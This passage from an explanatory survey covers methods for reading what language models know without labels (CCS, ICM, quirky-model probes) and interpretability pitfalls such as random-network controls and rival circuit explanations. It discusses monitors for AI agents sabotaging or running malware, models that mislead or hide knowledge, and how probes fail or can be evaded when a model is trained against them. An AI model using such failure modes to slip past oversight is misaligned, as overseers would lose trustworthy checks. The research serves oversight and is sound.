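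Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than science is, so people might never catch up by doing more science. But they also see reason for hope, because understanding a finished model could be far quicker than discovering the same knowledge from scratch, much as reading the code of a simulated world would be quicker than inferring its laws from within.

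The AlphaZero study is one of the few direct tests of whether people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept from examples. The grandmasters improved after a few puzzles per concept, which fits Wentworth's view, though the improvement may have had little to do with the particular concepts. The study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers taught only those that another network had learned from examples.

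## Experiments on finding what a model holds true without labels

Researchers use experiments to measure how well practical methods elicit latent knowledge, which the theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved doesn't establish. They choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the method, and use them only to score the result. The method then has to work without the answers, as it would for an overseer who couldn't check anything.

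The design is better at identifying bad methods than at confirming good ones. If a method fails on questions people can answer, it probably won't do better on questions nobody can. But success may depend on something special about easy questions, such as the fact that most people already believe the right answer. Researchers can't switch to questions that experts can't answer, because they would have no known answers to score against. Instead, they either use the harder part of an ordinary dataset as a stand-in or look for tasks where people guess badly but the correct answers are on record.

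### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. The researchers run the language model on both statements and record its activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from statements ending in "Yes" and the other from statements ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation for all "Yes" statements from the activation for each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

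In an invented example with a single activation, the average is 5 for "Yes" statements and 1 for "No" statements. For the cat question, the activation is 6.1 after "Yes" and 0.3 after "No", so subtracting the averages leaves 1.1 and −0.7. The probe multiplies these by a weight and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the statement is true. With a weight of 2, it outputs 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No". Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

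$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise get a perfect score.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
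| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The probe in the last row reverses truth and falsehood, yet its total is the same. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one. That step uses the hidden answers, although they also describe how it could in principle be done without them.

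Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most relevant test began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to induce further mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so UnifiedQA's activations still contained correct answers that its output no longer gave.

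### Other things that flip with negation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula isn't specific to truth. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". Suppose a probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its total is then zero in both cases, the best possible score:

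$$[1-(1-0)]^2 + 0^2 = 0 \qquad [0-(1-1)]^2 + 0^2 = 0$$

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the team also ran experiments. In the main ones, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. When the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as random guessing. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

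A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another experiment, on a different task, Alice never gave an opinion on the text. The prompt included only the information that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and the right answer about everything else. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights.

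Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the truth was still in the activations but wasn't the most prominent feature there. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. In the movie experiment, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the last word of the prompt.

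Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many, because a language model also represents the beliefs of many kinds of people, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Requiring features to obey more rules of logic would rule out one that tracks the word "banana", but probably not one that tracks Alice's opinion.

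### Models that err on cue

If labels help this much, an overseer might train a probe on easy questions that people can answer and hope it also works on hard ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets to make mistakes in certain contexts. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make one kind of systematic error when it contains the name Bob. On the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 21 + 34 = 55 and accepts 21 + 34 = 65.

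The team trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts with Bob. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 (0.5 is chance), and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best of the probes trained on easy questions scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the other two. When only the name changed, the best method recovered 89%.

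CCS recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is a serious setback, because the main reason to do without labels is to train on questions people can't answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, the share it recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the wording of the prompts varied, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

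Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to output. The models may compute the correct answer first and then convert it into Bob's answer, much as Leela's network identified winning moves and then discarded them.

Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers without correcting them. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case differed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. On three datasets where the models behaved almost the same for both names, the detectors still scored roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so they may have been responding partly to the name.

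The truth is probably easier to find in quirky models than in a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training. The fine-tuning that taught quirky models Bob's errors also taught them the right answers under Alice's name, and they can hardly apply Bob's rule without first computing the correct sum.

Newer results on moving from easy questions to hard ones are less encouraging. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts carried over to other questions that required recalling facts, but did much worse when the model had to count items in a list. Probes for arithmetic got worse quickly beyond a single operation. In at least one of the counting tasks, a probe trained on that task could read the truth, so the information was present but the probe trained on simple facts missed it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness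 in LLMs* (2026) cites further studies in which truth probes transferred poorly between datasets or became less reliable when statements were paraphrased or contained typos.

### Letting the model label its own examples

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that is coherent according to the model. ICM doesn't use probes or otherwise examine activations, so it isn't an interpretability method, but it is an alternative to CCS.

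ICM scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from all the others, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

Here is an invented example with four claims: 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 = 6, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 9. If the labels are true, false, true, false, the model can detect a pattern and might give each label a probability of 0.9, so the logarithms add up to 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.4. The labels true, false, false, true don't fit any single pattern, so the model might give each one a probability of only 0.3, for a total of −4.8. Labeling all four claims true would also be very predictable, but it would be inconsistent, because 2 + 3 can't equal both 5 and 6.

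Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start. The team then trains the model on the finished labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy for Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

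| Task | ICM | Training on human or correct labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

Of these experiments, the one on blog posts comes closest to testing a superhuman task with a known answer. The bloggers had stated their gender, but people who read the posts guessed it correctly only about 60% of the time. ICM did nearly as well as training on the true answers, so poor human judgment didn't limit it. However, everyone understands what "written by a man" means, so the model only had to apply a familiar idea better than people do.

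ICM can't find an idea that the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model. ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of replies, which the team used to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another Anthropic model gave the scores, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards more than truth. The team also used both kinds of labels to train reward models, which judge replies during training. With 5,000 examples, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. The team still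 expects ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman, but this comparison suggests the opposite.

Coherence might lead to truth because, as *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues, a pretrained model already contains the information that labels would supply, and seeking coherence brings it out. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate but less coherent ones on four datasets, by about eight percentage points on two collections of opinion-survey questions. This supports the claim that coherence matters, but it also fits Farquhar's worry, because a method that can bring out a coherent opinion may do so when the overseer wants a fact.

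### How much of the success was easy?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler methods on the same tasks. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it faced. Using the model's own answers as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

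Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by around ten percentage points with correct labels, but the label-free methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed. The additional correct labels probably taught the models something new, which methods that only bring out existing knowledge can't do.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the misconceptions task. The rule against contradictions used the hidden answers to group the replies to each question, so that all the true ones had to share one label and all the false ones the opposite label. A model that recognized one reply as false could therefore label the other replies to that question correctly without knowing anything about them. ICM's 90.9% may be partly due to this leak. CCS didn't have this information, so the large difference between the two methods on that task isn't a fair comparison.

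When the published ICM code was run on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. An overseer would need the correct answers to detect the peak and stop there.

### When truth isn't the most obvious property

All of these methods were tested under favorable conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that in the usual datasets, truth is the property that stands out most to the model, about half the training examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text.

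| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples, and repeats |
| CCS | Fits a probe to the consistency formula |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uses the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
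| Combined probe | Trains on the CCS formula and the labeled number statements together |
| Ensemble | Adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

The team didn't test ICM but used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute, which takes much less compute. They also ran prompts and probes with the correct labels to see how well a method could do at best.

The first tests used the 8-billion-parameter model and pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. The team added a line to each prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation points and question marks to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and switching a solution to the past or future tense changed it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's endorsement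 lowered accuracy most because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. They didn't measure salience separately, so their explanation is close to restating the result.

Some texts naturally contain a strong property that competes with truth. The team used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, in which accuracy was unrelated to whether a statement leaned left or right. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the PCA ensembles matched political leaning better than correctness. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained with correct labels on number comparisons. The model's ignorance may explain part of the failure, since a small model can recognize a party line more easily than it can check a politician's claim.

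The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched whether the comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was sexually explicit. In both cases, stating plainly in the prompt what the researchers wanted wasn't enough for most methods to find it.

### Rare threats

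An overseer who wants to detect sabotage will have mostly harmless examples to train on, and may have no malicious ones. This could be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is true, then the statements that end by calling their claim true are all true, and those that end by calling it false are all false. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

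On math problems, CCS and PCA did significantly worse after training only on correct solutions. They did as well as usual or better after training only on incorrect ones, which is surprising because the same reasoning predicts that they would do worse there too.

A more realistic dataset consisted of sequences of ten computer commands by an AI agent. In some sequences, the agent only worked on an assigned task, while in others it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them achieved an AUROC above 0.75 for distinguishing safe sequences from malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those training sequences, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

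The 0.87 is the most encouraging result in the study, because a probe trained on which of two numbers is larger helped to detect malware. But the dataset may have made the task easier. A weaker AI model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could have separated some of the sequences by style.

Performance was already low when half of the training sequences were malicious. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes this partly to other salient properties, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a probe that had learned to measure length would be no use for telling them apart.

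### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and others are beyond the model. A good method should score answers to both kinds in the middle, between "true" and "false". Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with statements of political values and measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the math. If right and wrong solutions score 1 and −1 and every political statement scores 0, the math accounts for 100%. If the method scores political statements with the same confidence as the math, splitting them between 1 and −1, the math accounts for only 50%.

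On the 70-billion-parameter model, every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on this test, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math itself. CCS had learned to separate math from politics, a consistent distinction that is useless for telling true from false. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The mixture is artificial, as the team admits, and the sharp difference between the two kinds of text probably made CCS's mistake more likely. But an overseer who asked such a system about a disputed policy could get a confident "true" that reflected only the model's political leaning.

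### Combining methods

The team had hoped that methods with different weaknesses would correct each other. The combined probe would use the unlabeled hard examples to find which properties stand out in them, and the labeled number comparisons to identify which of these is truth. The ensembles relied on having many probes. In one version, each probe's score counted positively if the probe agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. In another, probes that did well on the number comparisons got more weight.

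The ensembles of PCA probes were the only method whose answers about political statements matched the facts better than they matched political leaning, but they had no such advantage on the news comments. None of the combinations was reliable across all three problems. Voting can't help if most of the probes respond to the same wrong property. The team also tried Cluster-Norm, which other researchers had designed to deal with distracting properties by sorting activations into groups and normalizing each group separately. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt mentioned a professor.

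These results may even be too favorable, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which layer to probe (the one where CCS worked best on the ordinary math problems) and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". However, they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model or stricter consistency rules, and either might do better.

### Nobody to mark the answers

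Most of these experiments use tasks that people do well, such as checking school arithmetic or recognizing an angry review, and the models are usually worse at them than a careful person. A probe that detects what an informed person would say therefore scores about as well as one that detects what is true. Apart from the blog posts, these experiments include almost no questions that the model answers better than people do, and none of them includes a concept that only the model has.

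They also don't cover models that try to conceal their knowledge. Experiments in which researchers audit a model with a secret come closer to this case, although somebody still knows the secret.

Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody would notice. Suppose a company uses one of these methods to catch AI agents breaking the law in ways its staff would miss, but the probe has actually learned to detect how confidently an agent writes. The staff test it on cases they understand, and it works because the careless agents in those cases also write hesitantly. Once the probe is in use, a confident agent's crime gets the same reassuring score as honest work, and the company has no reason to investigate until someone discovers the damage.

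## False and rival explanations

A probe can pass every test its developers think of and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can catch such errors with a negative control, in which they run a method where there is nothing to find and check whether it produces a finding anyway. In 2009, neuroscientists ran one on a dead salmon. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analyses of the time identified places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations.

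The cause was a statistical oversight. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small regions in a brain scan separately, without the standard corrections for running many tests. If 10,000 regions contain only noise, a test with the usual 5% threshold will flag about 500 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet researchers have obtained plausible explanations of such networks from heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and even interventions.

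### Random networks as a control

One of the paper's own tests used BERT, an early language model from Google. The team trained probes on each layer to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The team then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. These probes did so well that the ones on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can probably still detect words such as "awful".

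The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if training had made no difference:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

If nine of 100 random copies match the trained model, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is too high to rule out chance.

Some findings pass the test. Probes can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a small language model's activations for its name. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word piece before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the last layers. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much of it was in the embeddings rather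 than in what the layers computed. This control randomized only the layers. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model had learned any geography at all.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which behavior they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would report a margin of uncertainty and show which alternatives the evidence rules out. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

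### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each model and of three untrained versions: one with random weights throughout, one with random weights but the trained embeddings, and the original model before training. As a further check, they fed the trained model random numbers in place of the embeddings, so that no word had a consistent representation and no description of a feature could be right.

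The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages on which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The same model then tried to use the description to pick out the passages in which the researchers had marked the words that activated the feature. A good description should make this easy.

On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the random-number inputs stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The test therefore became less informative as the models grew, which is discouraging for its use on superhuman models.

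Many of the descriptions of features in random networks were probably accurate. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random ones they mostly responded to one or a few. So the autoencoders had found something different in the trained models, but the usual score didn't detect it.

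Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They encoded 3,200 features in lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which researchers would usually take as a good sign. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A regularity that no scientist has noticed may well be rare, so autoencoders could easily miss it.

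The team also trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

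One of the partly random versions let each direction rotate by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it could still learn something. Even so, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, as the rival accounts of the reordering networks suggested. For example, the logic function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check for A without B, and for B without A. Another is to check that at least one input is 1, then rule out the case where both are.

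Here is an invented network with four neurons that does both:

$$p=\max(0, A-B) \qquad q=\max(0, B-A) \qquad r=A+B \qquad s=\max(0, A+B-1)$$

It computes the score p + q + r − 2s and outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| A, B | p | q | r | s | p + q | r − 2s | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
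| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who deletes r and s will find that the network still gets every answer right using p and q, and may conclude that it uses the first method. A colleague who deletes p and q will conclude that it uses the second. Both circuits have two neurons, so preferring the simpler one can't settle the disagreement.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labeled as logic gates in 535.8 different ways that fitted their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The team also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 placements,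 including some for each algorithm, for which every intervention had the predicted effect.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median count from the circuit search was 38 with two neurons per layer and 910,000 with five. No network had just one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

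The totals overstate the disagreement, because many of the explanations probably differ only in details. XOR also has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many candidates. The richer behavior of larger networks would rule out more, but those networks also contain more possible circuits. A bigger network that the team trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

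More targeted interventions can help. In the four-neuron example, with both inputs at 0, forcing either q or r to 1 changes the network's output from 0 to 1. Both pairs of neurons therefore matter, and neither researcher's account is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for an even simpler network. In a large network, different inputs may activate different backup pathways, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

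### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions of this kind also depend on a mapping, a rule for translating activations into the steps of the proposed algorithm. Suppose one layer of an XOR network has a single activation, with these values:

| A, B | Activation | At least one is 1? | Both are 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 0, 1 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
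| 1, 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The activations follow no obvious pattern, but a lookup table can translate them into the two steps of the second method. To test the translation, a researcher starts with the inputs 0 and 1 and changes "both are 1" from no to yes, which should change the method's answer from 1 to 0. The table translates the new state back into an activation of 0.9, and the network outputs 0. A different table would make the first method pass the same kind of test. Some combinations never occur, such as "both" without "at least one", but the table can assign each of these a spare activation value that leads to the predicted output.

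Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, if the mapping can be as complicated as necessary. The proof's assumptions are weak for a modern network. Every layer must keep enough information to tell the inputs apart and be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps.

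The team also trained flexible mappings on Pythia models. The task was to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to" with the right name. A Pythia model with random weights can't do this, but with a trained mapping, its responses to interventions matched a simple algorithm's predictions in 100% of the test cases. The mapping evidently supplied the computation that the network lacked.

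Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, which use weighted sums, as a probe does. In the sentence task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so the restricted test did distinguish a model that had learned the task from those that hadn't. But the restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. A linear mapping may therefore miss an unfamiliar concept that a superhuman model represents in a more complicated way, but allowing more flexible mappings risks finding concepts that aren't there.

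The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs therefore helps, but the random Pythia models passed that test on sentences held out from the mapping's training. A stricter test would use sentences of a different kind from those used in training.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

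Researchers can also judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes detected harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wording designed to trick a model into complying. The hardest test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

Ordinary probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could separate them, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

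The autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find mistakes in the data. The team used them to discover that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then removed these differences. Simpler methods might have found these differences too. Given these results and other teams' disappointing ones, the team decided to put less work into improving autoencoders, though it did not consider them useless.

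Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. The comparison also favored probes because it used a concept that people could label. Autoencoders might therefore still be useful for discovery, as in the work on Alzheimer's disease and proteins, and Nanda considered this their most promising use. Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without changing its behavior.

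Tests by Korznikov and colleagues have since added to doubts about autoencoders. By late 2026, some researchers were returning to the study of individual neurons, which the field had largely abandoned.

### Were networks ever tangled?

Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks can be understood directly. If so, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

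Part of the evidence is a reinterpretation of classic examples, such as the neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. InceptionV1 is an early image model, and people could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons. In these versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that flaws in the old design caused neurons to respond to unrelated things. When a network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular types, but don't combine unrelated things.

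Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

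Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since, but the two figures are hard to compare because so much of the difference could come from how people count. Goodfire would also benefit commercially if networks were easy to read.

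Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some outside support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron might seem to have two unrelated jobs.

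In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Labels gave an advantage here, as they did in DeepMind's comparison.

Even if each neuron is readable, a single prediction may involve very many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. In one large model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts tested raised prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model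 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

Reading neurons directly removes one source of error, because researchers no longer depend on a second network to divide the first into parts. But it doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one XOR network while working with individual neurons. The essay's examples are mostly concepts that people already have, so they don't show whether people could interpret a neuron that represents a new concept.

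### Standards for a convincing explanation

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed standards for inferring a mechanism from observations inside a network. They warn that every result depends on the measurement method, and they want researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A study that finds meaningful neurons should check whether the information is also spread across groups of neurons, and a study of groups should check whether a few neurons are enough.

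Researchers should then show that the network uses the information they have found, and work out what each part does with it. Interventions can mislead them, as they can in biology. If scientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions. In language models, later parts can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. To identify what a part does, researchers should predict which other quantities an intervention will change and which it won't.

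The next step is to find out how the parts depend on each other. In mice, a region on each side of the brain helps plan movements. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. The same approach works on the four-neuron XOR network. Deleting either pair of neurons leaves its answers unchanged, but deleting both makes it output 0 every time, so each pair was backing up the other.

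Researchers should also check what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Some language models keep roughly the same algorithm as they grow, although different parts carry it out. In such models, a claim about the algorithm would hold more widely than a claim about particular neurons.

These standards would expose many of the errors in this section, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Compact proofs provide a number, but so far only for small networks. Comparison with random copies works on large models, but it can show only that a finding depends on training, and a model also learns its mistakes and shortcuts from training.

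### When nobody can judge the answer

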